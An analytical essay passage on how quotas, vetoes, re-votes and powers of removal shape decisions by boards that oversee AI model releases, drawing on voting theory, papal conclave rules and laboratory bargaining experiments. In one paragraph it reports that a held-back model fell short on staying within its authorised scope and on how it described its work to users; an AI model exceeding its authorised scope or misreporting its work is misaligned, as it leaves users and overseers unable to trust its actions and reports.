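With a quota of four, the member in the middle decides, and he prefers Diaz but would only wait a week for her. With a quota of five or six, the three Evans supporters win because most of Diaz's supporters don't care very much. Under unanimity, the outcome depends mostly on the most stubborn member on each side, and the one who would wait ten weeks gets his way. The example illustrates Kwiek's main result, that a supermajority rule moves power from the median voter to more extreme voters. In his model, members decide how long to wait by considering what the others are likely to do, rather than having limits fixed in advance.

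Kwiek also finds that some supermajority rules choose better than simple majority does, if one adds up how much each member cares. In the example, the limits of Evans's supporters add up to 20 weeks and those of Diaz's supporters to 16, so Evans is the better choice on this measure. But Kwiek and colleagues point out that the 2014 comparison was about the quality of the choice, which they measure separately from the burden of waiting. With a quota of five, the seven members spend a combined 13 weeks holding out for a candidate whose total is only 4 weeks higher. A further problem for an AI board is that members may feel strongly because of a financial stake or a friendship, while the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote.

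### Who pays for delay at an AI company?

The side that loses less by delay tends to win a war of attrition. Suppose winning is worth 12 to both management and the overseers, and each month of delay takes away 4 from management and 1 from the overseers. Management cannot gain by waiting more than three months, even if it then wins, while the overseers could wait for almost twelve. If both sides know this, management may as well give in at once. Kwiek and colleagues cite earlier theory in which even a slight advantage makes victory nearly certain. They also warn that their own results would change if one side were known to be less patient, as is very likely at an AI company.

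In November 2026, less than two weeks after becoming a listed company, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote of "costly delays". Shareholders, including employees who own shares, lose income from such a delay or receive it later, and customers wait longer. An overseer who owns no shares loses none of that money. Amodei chose this delay himself and was not in a standoff with his board, but a delay caused by a standoff would affect these groups in the same way.

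Delay also burdens overseers, who give up time, may take the public blame for a stalled product, and may face attempts to replace them. Management can also make waiting easier for itself. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued during the pause and would win back some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The US Senate offers a parallel. Its members can block a vote by prolonging debate, which is called a filibuster, and this used to hold up all other business. Kwiek and colleagues mention the argument that rule changes in 1970, which let the Senate keep several bills open at once, made filibusters less burdensome. Similarly, if a board can continue other work while one decision is stuck, that decision may stay stuck for longer.

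Many disputes about releases would not become wars of attrition. Kwiek and colleagues' analysis applies when everybody agrees that the committee must eventually pick one of the options. If a model stays inside the company by default, members who want to hold it back already have what they want and lose little by waiting. If the default is release, the same is true of members who want to release it. The analysis fits decisions that a company cannot leave open, such as appointing a chief executive or responding to a security breach.

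### The conclave and its falling quota

The Catholic Church cannot leave the papacy vacant forever, so the conclave, the meeting of cardinals that elects a pope, is a true war of attrition. A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes. The church has tried two ways to prevent long conclaves. One was to make delay more unpleasant. Kwiek and colleagues recount that Gregory X's rules of 1274 made the cardinals sleep in one room and, after five days, cut their food to bread, water and a little wine. The other was to lower the share of votes needed to win.

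*Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996) allowed up to four ballots a day for three days, then three series of seven ballots, with a pause of up to a day before each series. If no pope had been elected after about 33 ballots and twelve days, an absolute majority of the cardinals could decide how to proceed. They could then elect a pope by absolute majority, with or without limiting the vote to the two leading candidates.

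The numbers from the 2025 conclave illustrate the flaw in the 1996 rule. There were 133 electors, so a candidate needed 89 votes, as Catholic Review reported, and any 45 cardinals could block him. An absolute majority was 67. Suppose the 1996 rule had still applied and 67 cardinals had backed the same man on the first ballot. The other 66 could have blocked him for only twelve days. His supporters could have waited instead of looking for a compromise, and his opponents, knowing this, would have had little reason to put everyone through another thirty ballots. A quota of 89 that will certainly fall to 67 is therefore close to a quota of 67 from the start. A critic in National Catholic Reporter made the same point about a first-ballot majority.

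Waiting makes sense for the majority only if its preferred candidate is worth twelve days of delay and it can hold together that long. The single conclave under this rule, in 2005, chose Benedict XVI on its second day. A minority may have given up early because it expected to lose, or most cardinals may just have liked him. The rules require the cardinals to burn their ballots and seal the tallies, so the public record does not show which explanation is right.

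Benedict XVI (2007) repealed the provision, noting that his predecessor had received many weighty petitions for the old rule. If the same run of ballots fails, the cardinals now spend a day in prayer, reflection and discussion. They then choose between the top two candidates from the previous ballot, neither of whom can vote, and the winner still needs two-thirds. With only two candidates the cardinals cannot cycle, but they can still deadlock, since a split of 70 to 61 elects nobody. Benedict accepted that risk so that a bare majority would have to persuade some of its opponents.

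An AI board could easily repeat the 1996 mistake. Suppose a board of seven needs five votes to release a model, but only four after three failed attempts. Four members who want a release can then get it by waiting until three attempts have failed, so the three who object lose the protection the higher quota was meant to give them.

### When is a new vote justified?

The argument for allowing re-votes is that facts can change after a vote. *Rescission of Previous ANC Action* (2001), from the D.C. Office of the Attorney General, quotes a text of Robert's Rules that gives new information or a changed situation as the reason for reconsidering, and information about a new model keeps arriving. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems said that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work, although CBS News' *OpenAI holds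 off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that it was less prone to laziness than earlier models. If a board had approved the release before learning of these shortcomings, even one member who had read the results would have had a good reason to demand another vote.

Evidence can also justify ending a delay. Beaumont reports that OpenAI, which had paused the training of its most advanced models, would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its pause if he was disappointed with security progress by January. In both cases, ending the delay depends on progress with safeguards, so asking the same question every week would achieve nothing.

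Re-votes may prevent some deadlocks. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, a voter blocks a change she favours because she fears being stuck with it. She might accept a restricted release now if she could force a new vote later. The option of a new vote would not persuade her to publish the weights, since publication can't be undone.

Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is new. If the majority does, it can ignore a minority that is right. If the members who want the vote judge for themselves, they can count any rerun of an old test as new evidence. An outside evaluator would be more neutral than either, but the company hires the evaluators that the White House accord calls for.

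## What happens if a minority can force members to be replaced?

A minority that keeps losing 3–2 votes on a five-member board may try to change who sits on it. It can demand that a colleague leave, refuse to renew her term, or reject candidates for an empty seat. These powers differ most in what happens when the members cannot agree.

| Power | Example on a board of five | If the members cannot agree |
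|---|---|---|
| Removing a sitting member | Two members want a colleague to leave halfway through her term | She keeps her seat |
| Refusing to renew a term | Two members oppose giving her a second term | Her seat falls empty, or she stays until a successor arrives |
| Rejecting a candidate | Two members turn down everyone whom the others propose | The seat stays empty |

A minority can reject candidates more easily than it can refuse renewals or remove members. If an appointment needs four votes out of five, any two members can block it without a special rule. The United States emptied the appeals body of the World Trade Organization by refusing to approve new members, and OpenAI's directors could not agree on new colleagues in 2023. Refusing to renew a member's term may achieve nothing, because a Delaware director normally stays in office until a successor takes over. Removing a member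 is hardest, because in an ordinary Delaware company the shareholders can remove a director but the other directors cannot.

Suppose any two of five members can remove a colleague, and decisions require a majority of the members in office. The board votes 3–2 to hold back a model. The two members who lost can remove one opponent, making the split 2–2, and then another, letting them win 2–1 without anyone changing their mind. But the majority can remove members too, and if the sides take turns, it wins even if the minority starts. After one removal on each side, the split is 2–1 for holding back the model, and the one remaining supporter of release cannot remove anyone alone. The minority needs two removals in a row, so whether the model is released could depend on how many motions the chair allows in one meeting.

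### How long does it take to find an acceptable board?

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the threshold for replacement matters. Suppose an outside panel picks five people at random from a large pool, and each independently has a 20% chance of objecting to the group as a whole. If at least k of them object, all five leave and the panel picks a new slate.

If one objection is enough to reject a slate, it survives only when all five people accept it, with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. If two objections are needed, a slate also survives when exactly one person objects, which adds 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41 percentage points. The expected number of slates is one divided by the probability that a slate survives.

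| Objections necessary (k) | Chance that a slate survives | Expected number of slates | Expected number if each person has a 40% chance of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 74% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 94% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The right to force members to be replaced is much less disruptive when it takes two objectors instead of one. When one is enough, the disruption depends heavily on how often members object, and it is worse on a larger board because each extra member might object.

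Even so, these searches end fairly soon, because the objectors leave with everyone else and the next five people may be easier to please. Suppose instead that the objectors are permanent members of the board who can veto any candidate for an empty seat, and that they accept one in ten. The board then needs ten candidates on average, which takes 30 months if each one takes three months to find and examine. The chance that the seat is still empty is 66% after a year and 12% after five years.

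How much a second objector lengthens the wait depends on how closely her tastes match the first's. If two permanent members each accept one candidate in ten and like the same people, the average wait is still 30 months. If their tastes are unrelated, only one candidate in a hundred satisfies both, and the average wait rises to 25 years. If each accepts only people whom the other rejects, the seat is never filled.

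Permanent members also have less reason to compromise, because they keep their seats when they reject a candidate, while someone who rejects a whole slate in the first example gives up her own. If the quota is fixed, a permanent member may even prefer to leave the vacancy unfilled.

### Why a group of five might shrink to three

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies groups whose members can expel one another, such as juntas and ruling councils. In its model, any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest. Everyone wants to stay, and to have fewer colleagues so that their own share of the power is larger. Nobody can make a binding promise, and expelled members cannot return.

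If a majority expels the other members, some of its own members may be expelled next. A group is therefore stable if every smaller majority inside it would be unstable. The table is for groups whose members have almost equal power, with differences just large enough to break ties.

| Size | Who could expel the others? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is nobody to expel | Yes |
| 2 | The slightly stronger member | No |
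| 3 | Any two, but the stronger of them would then expel the weaker | Yes |
| 4 | Any three, who would then be safe | No |
| 5 | Any three, who would then be safe | No |
| 6 | Three who hold slightly more than half the power | No |
| 7 | Only groups of four, five or six, and none of these is stable | Yes |

In a group of five, three members can safely expel the other two because a group of three is stable. Two of the three could expel the third, but the weaker of those two would be expelled next, so he refuses. Each larger stable size is twice the previous one plus one, which gives 7, 15 and 31. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

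If every member has one vote, ties change which board sizes are stable. A board of two is stable because neither member can outvote the other. A board of three is therefore unstable, since any two members can expel the third and then be safe from each other. Repeating the argument gives stable sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A board of five is unstable in both versions, but it loses two members in the first version and only one in this one. If the chair has a second vote to break ties, the stable sizes are again 1, 3 and 7.

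### Where a legally constituted board differs

Most company boards do not meet the conditions for this kind of purge. Directors who want to remove a colleague usually have to persuade shareholders, or whoever else elects the board. Removing a director also leaves a vacant seat to fill. If three members of a five-seat board drove out the other two, the replacements might side with the members who had left. If the quorum were four, the remaining three could not hold a valid meeting.

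Members of a safety committee may also lack a motive to remove one another. A junta's members divide money and power, so those who remain gain when the group shrinks, whereas the remaining members of a safety committee would mostly have more reading to do. Contracts and courts can also enforce some promises that the model assumes are unenforceable. The theory is therefore a better guide to a committee that controls its own membership and has something valuable to divide than to an ordinary board, where a majority needs outside help to remove a member.

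Members may still want to change the membership in order to change policy. Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026) analyse this motive alone in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*. Their voters do not care about keeping their own place and vote for whichever membership would produce a policy closer to their views. If all disagreements lie on one scale and the group adopts its median member's position, no majority wants to change who belongs. With two or more separate issues, some groups are unstable whatever method turns the members' views into a policy, provided that the method gives a group in full agreement the policy it wants.

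One of their examples has three members. Suppose the horizontal scale measures how openly a company releases its models, and the vertical scale measures how much it spends on outside testing. The members stand at (1, 3.5), (1, –3.5) and (–5, 0), and the group's policy is the average of their positions, (–1, 0). A second trio is the mirror image of the first, so its policy is (1, 0). The first two members are about 4 units from their own group's policy but only 3.5 from the other group's. The first trio therefore votes 2–1 to hand all three seats to the second, which then votes 2–1 to hand them back.

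Real directors rarely vote themselves out of office, and the example also assumes that directors don't look ahead. Lageschulte and Nishimura note that far-sighted voters who care enough about the future would rather merge the two groups than keep swapping them. Their general proof also relies on people who give up their own votes. It uses 27 voters, 21 at the corners of a triangle and six inside it. Whatever the group's policy, a majority prefers the position of one of those six and would make that person the only voter.

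To illustrate the result about newcomers, suppose six directors on a board disagree only about how quickly to release models. A seventh is neutral on speed but wants legal protection for employees who report safety problems. If her presence shifts policy on that new issue alone, the policy moves away from what all six colleagues want, and they would all vote to remove her. If she sided with the faster or the slower camp, that camp would gain something on release speed and might want to keep her. A board that controlled its own membership could therefore lose a specialist because she stayed out of its main dispute. This assumes that her colleagues' views on the new issue are fixed, so she cannot persuade them.

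### Refusing another term

Renewals change a board more slowly, one seat at a time. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) models a committee of fixed size whose members serve terms. When a term ends, the other members choose between the incumbent and a possible replacement. Each votes for whoever is closer to their own position on a single scale.

Under majority rule, the committee can drift any distance from where it began. Suppose four members sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale of openness. The member at 0 comes up for renewal against a challenger just below 4. The member at 1 votes to renew, but those at 2 and 3 are closer to the challenger, who wins 2–1. The member at 1 comes up next and loses in the same way to someone just below 5. After four such votes, all the original members have been replaced and the committee stands at almost 4, 5, 6 and 7.

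Alon and colleagues get this result by letting an adversary choose both which members come up for renewal and who challenges them. Ordinary turnover would be less one-sided. But if management proposes the candidates for its own oversight body, it has one of the adversary's two powers.

Requiring one vote more than a majority limits how far the board can drift. In the example, a challenger would then need all three votes. The first newcomer could not be above 2, because the member at 1 would otherwise prefer the incumbent. No matter how many renewals followed, no newcomer could be more than three points outside the original range. Letting a minority force replacements has the opposite effect. If one vote out of three were enough to bring in a challenger, every step of the drift to 7 would still be possible, and so would many steps that a majority would have refused.

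A member can be permanently safe from replacement only if a challenger needs more than three-quarters of the votes. The committee must also have two clusters of members far apart and one person in the middle. That person is safe because any challenger who pleases one cluster more will please the other less. The threshold has to be this high because, under a lower one, later appointments could move the clusters towards the middle until the protection disappeared. On a board of five, four members vote on the fifth, so a challenger must need all four votes for the threshold to exceed three-quarters.

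### Who gets the empty seat?

*Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations* (Moisson and Tirole, 2026) examines when a self-perpetuating body, such as Anthropic's trust, will choose the best person for a vacancy. In the model, the body has an even number of members, who belong to two camps. In each period, one member leaves at random and the rest elect a successor by majority. Members like colleagues who are talented and colleagues from their own camp, but they care more about talent.

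A camp with a comfortable majority hires the most talented candidate, whichever camp that person belongs to, but a camp with a bare majority may hire a less talented ally to keep control. Suppose one of six members has left and the other five are split 3–2. If the majority hires a talented person from the other camp, the body is tied 3–3, and there is a 50% chance that the next departure leaves the old majority outnumbered 3–2 and without control of later appointments. If it hires a mediocre ally, it leads 4–2 and still has a majority after the next departure.

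If a majority member expects to stay and the board hires from the other camp, two of the five other members will be his allies, so the next departure will have a 40% chance of ending his camp's control. If the talented outsider is worth one unit more to him than the mediocre ally, he prefers the ally when losing control would reduce the value he gets from later appointments by more than 2.5 units (1 ÷ 0.4). This leaves aside discounting and the other benefits of a larger majority.

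Members who expect to stay longer care more about those later appointments, so they have more reason to pass over talented candidates. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because a majority that is unsure how a new colleague will vote or who will attend may want a larger margin before it takes a risk.

Moisson and Tirole consider an outside authority that occasionally overrules a narrow majority and appoints the better candidate from the other camp. The majority foresees this and starts choosing allies earlier to build up a reserve. Rewards for good appointments don't have this side effect, because they don't threaten control. A minority's right to force replacements would probably work more like overruling, because a camp that expects to lose a member at its opponents' demand has a reason to hold five seats out of six instead of four.

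The conclusions depend on two clearly defined camps and on members who can judge talent before they vote. Members of a safety board may honestly disagree about what talent means, so a candidate who seems mediocre to one camp may seem wise to the other.

### Can the incumbents' veto keep a bad board in place?

In *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (2010), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin returned to the question of membership. In this later model, everyone benefits from a competent government, but its members value their seats more than competence. A new government needs wide support among the citizens and may also need the consent of some current members. Everyone anticipates where a change will lead.

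In one example, a board has three seats and six people are available to fill them, from A, with an ability of 6, down to F, with an ability of 1. The shareholders support any change that eventually leads to a better board, but at least one sitting member must agree to it. The board starts with the three least able people, D, E and F.

D would keep her seat and have better colleagues if she agreed to replace E and F with A and B. But she refuses because she foresees that, once in office, either A or B could agree to replace her with C. E and F refuse for the same reason, so the worst possible board stays in office permanently.

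| Sitting members who must agree | Where a board of D, E and F ends up | Total ability | How many of the 20 possible boards would stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 15 | 1 |
| One | D, E, F | 6 | 2 |
| Two | A, D, E | 11 | 4 |
| Three | D, E, F | 6 | 20 |

Without vetoes, the best board takes office at once. Any veto allows at least one worse board to survive, but adding vetoes does not always make the outcome worse. Suppose the board starts with D, E and F, the three least able people, and two members must agree to any change. D and E can safely replace F with A, because A would later need the consent of one of them to make another change, and each knows that helping A against the other would put her own seat at risk. Requiring two consents therefore produces a better board from this starting point than requiring one. From most other starting points, requiring only one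 consent does at least as well, since every board except D, E and F then gives way to the best one.

Here, members reject good colleagues because those colleagues would be free to replace them. The reasoning is similar in Donaldson and colleagues' model, where directors keep a bad chief executive because a good one would be harder to replace later.

A column on VoxEU applies the question to the Soviet Union in the 1980s and to Iran, whose government seemed full of incompetent politicians although the country had well-trained bureaucrats. Both governments could also use force against their critics, so these examples do not show how much the incumbents' vetoes contributed. The assumption that everyone agrees on who is competent is also doubtful for an AI oversight body, because a member who vetoes a candidate may sincerely think the candidate is reckless.

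A veto may not protect its holder's influence. Alon and colleagues describe a growing group whose founder stands at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Candidates arrive in pairs, and the founder's veto means that only the one closer to him can join. If that candidate also needs the support of more than half the members, the group ends up admitting only people close to 0. A candidate at 0.9 who faces one at 0.5 often gets too few votes, so nobody joins, but a candidate at 0.3 who faces one at 0.1 easily gets enough. Each time someone like the candidate at 0.3 joins, the membership moves away from the founder and the next candidate at 0.9 is less likely to succeed. Most boards have a fixed number of seats, so the result applies more to a trust or council that expands.

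### The case for protecting members from removal

A veto can be worse for a board when the member who holds it can lose her seat. In the example with six candidates, D blocks a better board because she fears being removed. If nobody could ever remove her, she could accept A and B without risk, and the board's total ability would rise from 6 to 14, one short of the maximum. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly argue that a dictatorship with a secure, king-like ruler may adapt better to changing circumstances than a junta, because junta members who hold vetoes have more reason to fear being dropped.

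Secure seats also let members vote as they think right. Suppose two members of a five-member board want to release a model and can demand the removal of a colleague who is the third vote against it. If she would rather change her vote than lose her seat, the threat of removal is enough, and the minutes will show an ordinary 3–2 decision to release. Members who oppose a release are likely to face more of this pressure than those who support one, because delay costs the company money.

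But a member who is hard to remove may be wrong, negligent or too close to management, and the others then have to work around her. Members with long tenures also have more to gain from controlling who joins them, according to Moisson and Tirole's result. The balance depends partly on what a bad member can do. Four trustees can usually outvote a careless fifth, but if decisions must be unanimous, she can block them, and they have a strong case for removing her.

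Protecting members from removal does not limit the other two powers either. If two colleagues can block both a member's renewal and every proposed successor, and the rules do not let her stay on in the meantime, they can force her out by waiting for her term to end, even if nobody can dismiss her.

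## Do real committees behave as the theory predicts?

Much of the theory so far assumes that members predict their colleagues' votes and act accordingly. Economists and political scientists can test this in a laboratory, where volunteers vote in small groups and are paid according to the result. Most of these experiments measure whether a higher quota leads to more mistakes or delay, and how much a member gains from being able to block a decision.

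### Voting against one's own evidence

Letting a single no vote stop a release may protect less well against releasing a dangerous model than it seems to. The theorists Feddersen and Pesendorfer gave a reason to doubt this kind of protection in 1998, using the example of a jury that must be unanimous to convict.

Suppose six jurors initially think the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each then privately sees one piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time. A juror whose evidence points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other five all vote guilty. If those five are following their evidence, five pieces point to guilt and one to innocence, so the probability of guilt is 97% and he should vote guilty despite his own evidence.

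If every juror always did this, a guilty vote would tell the others nothing, so in the theory jurors do it only some of the time. With n jurors, the chance s that a juror votes guilty on evidence of innocence has to satisfy

((0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 / 0.3.

The left side measures how strongly the other jurors' guilty votes indicate guilt, and the right side measures how strongly the juror's own evidence indicates innocence. Under simple majority, jurors can just vote according to their own evidence.

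| Jury | Votes necessary to convict | Chance of a guilty vote on evidence of innocence | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 0% | 7% | 26% |
| 6 | 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% |

In theory, a six-person jury that must be unanimous convicts more than twice as many innocent people as one that needs only four votes.

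*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this prediction with juries of three and six, under majority rule and unanimity, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict when their own evidence favoured innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

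Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both findings by allowing for human error, which matters a lot when one mistaken vote can acquit. Suppose that, on the unanimous jury of six, jurors with evidence of innocence vote guilty 50% of the time instead of 65%, and jurors with evidence of guilt vote innocent 5% of the time. The jury then convicts only 7% of innocent defendants. If jurors under majority rule also vote against their evidence 5% of the time, they convict 9%, so unanimity is now slightly safer for innocent defendants.

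For a board that must be unanimous to release a model, releasing a dangerous one is like convicting an innocent defendant. The experiment suggests that unanimity protects against this mistake, even though some members will vote to release a model when their own evidence is against it. But if the theory is right about the last column, the board also holds back about half of the models it should release.

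A board may be able to keep each member's veto and make fewer errors. Under unanimity every no vote is a veto, so a member with mild doubts has to either block the proposal or hide her doubts. Under majority rule with a veto, she can vote no without blocking anything, and the proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody uses a veto. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested the prediction that groups make better use of their members' information under this second rule, and it held. The theory also predicted individual votes fairly well. In the example with six jurors, the average of the two error rates would fall from 34% to 16% if nobody used the veto.

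That result concerns groups trying to combine what their members know. Members who want different things may use their vetoes to bargain.

### What discussion changes

Jurors in the theory cannot tell each other what they have seen, whereas directors normally talk before they vote. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) tested how much this matters by comparing simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the direction the theory predicts. Discussion made these differences significantly smaller and improved the groups' choices in every case.

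Once six jurors with common interests have told each other what they saw, they all have the same evidence and should reach the same verdict, so it hardly matters whether conviction takes four votes or six. It's more surprising that discussion also helped when interests conflicted, because those members had a reason to mislead each other.

This is probably the most reassuring result for an oversight body, since it suggests that the quota affects the quality of decisions less than the theory of silent voting implies. But members can only share evidence they have. If six directors have all read the same briefing from management, they have one piece of evidence between them, and discussion won't add another. A board would benefit more from discussion if some of its members had spoken to the company's safety researchers and others to an outside evaluator.

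Whether members vote all at once or one after another can also matter, although in theory jurors should do equally well either way. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compares the two methods under majority and unanimity rules and finds that people behave significantly differently. A chair who goes round the table may therefore get a different result from one who collects written ballots, even with the same members and the same quota.

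Discussion also takes time. In the experiment behind *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of talk increased the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. If it did, the members received fixed payments totaling less than the money they could have shared. Groups still talked longer when they had to be unanimous.

### How much delay does unanimity cause?

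In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock argued that a higher quota protects members from decisions that harm them but encourages each member to hold out for concessions. Miller and Vanberg tested whether people bargain harder when everyone has a veto in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*.

In the experiment, 48 Oxford students divided £20 in groups of three, half of them under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each member proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer chose one at random to count. If that proposal failed, the pot shrank by 10% and the group tried again. The students played 15 games, in new groups each time, and received the money from one game chosen at random.

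In theory, neither rule should cause delay. A member who rejects the first offer can expect, on average, a third of the remaining £18, which is £6, or 30% of the original pot. The proposer therefore offers 30% to each colleague whose vote he needs. Under majority rule he needs one vote and keeps 70%, while under unanimity he needs both and keeps 40%.

| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| First-round proposals that passed | 87% | 70% |
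| Members who rejected an offer at the predicted level | 48% | 64% |
| Members who rejected an offer below that level | 92% | 100% |

Some of the extra failures under unanimity come from needing a third yes vote. The other two rows of the table show that members also rejected low offers more often under unanimity, but they accepted about nine in ten offers above 31% under both rules.

Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that someone who rejects an offer under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next round, whereas under unanimity the others cannot leave her out. They looked at the 22 cases under unanimity in which a member voted against the proposal that counted. On average, these members turned down 28% of the pot and received an offer of 32% in the next round. If the second figure is a share of the smaller pot, they turned down £5.60 and then received an offer of £5.76, so rejecting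 the first offer gained them 16 pence and cost their group £2.

The evidence for the gap in passage rates isn't very strong. The gap is barely statistically significant, and Miller and Vanberg warn that their test may exaggerate its significance because it treats every vote as independent, even though the same people voted many times.

Unanimity did make the outcomes much fairer. Almost every proposal under that rule gave each member at least 30%. Under majority rule, about half of the proposals in the first game were equal three-way splits, but over the last ten games more than three-quarters gave one member nothing. The students had learned that they could leave somebody out. Members of a board that decides by majority could similarly learn to ignore their most cautious colleague, though having to keep working together may discourage them.

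The 70% passage rate matches what we would expect if each of the proposer's two colleagues independently accepted 84% of the time. At the same acceptance rate, only 49% of proposals would pass on a board of five, where four colleagues must accept. The actual effect of group size seems to be milder. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. But unanimity added no more delay in larger groups than in smaller ones, though they had expected it to.

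People also hold out more when they lose little by waiting. Miller and Vanberg cite an earlier experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, in which first-round proposals failed more often when the pot kept its full value than when it halved after each failure. An oversight body whose members lose nothing by waiting could therefore be slower to agree than the Oxford students, who lost a tenth of their money each time a proposal failed.

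### When waiting is worth it

In those experiments the pot can only shrink, so the group gains nothing by delaying. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) examines groups whose pot may grow if they wait, and explains why majority rule can then do worse than unanimity.

Suppose three members can divide £100 now or £140 next month, and each is equally likely to make next month's proposal. By waiting, each can expect about £47. Under majority rule, today's proposer can offer one colleague £47 and keep £53. Neither of them gains by waiting, so they agree at once. The third member gets nothing, and the group loses the extra £40. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to pay each colleague £47 and would keep only £6, so he prefers to wait, and the group shares £140 next month.

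*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* calls the majority's mistake an "unjustified agreement", as opposed to an "unjustified delay". A board makes an unjustified agreement if it votes to release a model a week before an important test result arrives, and an unjustified delay if it keeps the model back when no further test could change anyone's mind. Unanimity is therefore most useful when the board is still learning about a model.

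### What one member gains from a veto

Unanimity gives every member a veto, but Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, studied committees in which only one member has one. According to Miller and Vanberg's description, groups of three divided money by majority vote, but one member could block any division that the other two supported. This member was predicted to gain at the others' expense. Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, distinguishes urgent committees, where the money shrinks by 50% after a failed proposal, from non-urgent ones, where it shrinks by 5%.

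The standard theory implies that this difference has a very large effect. If each member is equally likely to propose, and a fraction δ of the pot survives a failed proposal, the veto holder's average share is (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ), and the other two members split the rest.

| | Pot shrinks by 50% | Pot shrinks by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Veto holder's share when she proposes | 86% | 92% |
| Veto holder's share when someone else proposes | 21% | 80% |
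| Veto holder's average share | 43% | 84% |
| Average share of each other member | 29% | 8% |

Without a veto, each member would average a third of the total. If members lose a lot from delay, the veto holder will accept a colleague's offer of 21%, because she would lose more by refusing. If they lose little, she can refuse anything below 80%.

The experiment supported the main prediction. Veto holders received larger shares, whether they made the proposal or responded to one. Their colleagues were substantially more willing to compromise than the veto holders were. Committees with a veto holder also took longer to decide and reached less consensus, although the theory behind the table predicts immediate agreement.

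The same pattern might appear on an AI board with one veto holder if its members can trade. They can't divide a yes-or-no decision on releasing a model, but they can bargain over which customers get access, how much testing the company pays for, or who fills the next vacancy. A patient member with a veto could get most of what she wants on all of these. This may be good if she is the only member who represents the public, but a founder with a veto would have the same advantage.

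### Repeated votes and forced replacement

In most of these experiments a decision ends the game. On a real board, a policy usually stays in force until the members replace it. Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* shows that a veto is even more powerful when decisions stay in force this way. In his model a group repeatedly divides a dollar, and the last division stands until the members agree on another. The veto holder eventually gets almost everything, whatever the starting division.

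Suppose a change needs the support of the veto holder and one other member, and everybody accepts any immediate gain. The veto holder starts with 40 cents, and her two colleagues, Ana and Ben, have 30 each.

| | Veto holder | Ana | Ben | Who supports the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 30 | 30 | – |
| First vote | 65 | 35 | 0 | Veto holder and Ana |
| Second vote | 95 | 0 | 5 | Veto holder and Ben |
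| Third vote | 98 | 2 | 0 | Veto holder and Ana |

Ana gained 5 cents in the first vote and lost 35 in the second. More patient members would foresee this, and Nunnari finds that patience slows the process. Limiting the veto holder's control of the agenda also slows it, but neither stops it. A board that gives one member a veto should therefore be careful about also making her the chair.

Members of Nunnari's committees can replace a policy, but a minority cannot demand a new vote on a question that the majority considers settled. The committees in Kwiek and colleagues' experiments also vote repeatedly, but they do so because they haven't yet reached a decision. There seems to be no published experiment on re-votes forced by a minority, or on committees whose members can remove one another or block one another's reappointment. Predictions about these cases therefore rest on theory and the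 history of real institutions.

A basic test would not be difficult. Researchers could pay groups of five to choose between a safe and a risky option. In some groups any two members could demand another vote, and in others any two could replace a colleague. The researchers could then count how often a sound decision is reversed and how often a member changes her vote for fear of losing her seat.

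### What a laboratory leaves out

Miller and Vanberg acknowledge that the students in their experiment could bargain only by rejecting proposals, while real legislators also talk to one another and meet lobbyists and voters. The students also stayed anonymous and joined a new group for each game, so they couldn't build reputations as trustees who serve together for years can. A trustee known to be stubborn may win more concessions, and cause more delay, than anyone in the experiment. Another may give way on small matters because she needs her colleagues' goodwill on large ones.

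Students in a laboratory experiment are free to block a division to get a larger share, but a director who blocks a decision to get something for herself may be breaking her legal duty of loyalty to the company. Such experiments may therefore overstate how selfishly directors would use a veto. They may also understate how stubborn directors would be, since a director who believes that the law or her conscience forbids a release won't change her vote for a slightly better offer.

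Career concerns and public pressure could push directors toward either delay or approval. A director who delays a popular product may lose future board seats, and one who approves a model that later causes harm may lose her reputation. Secrecy weakens some of this pressure, but it also makes discussion less useful. Participants in an experiment can usually tell each other everything they know, whereas a director may be unable to say who told her about a security flaw because she has promised to protect that employee's identity.

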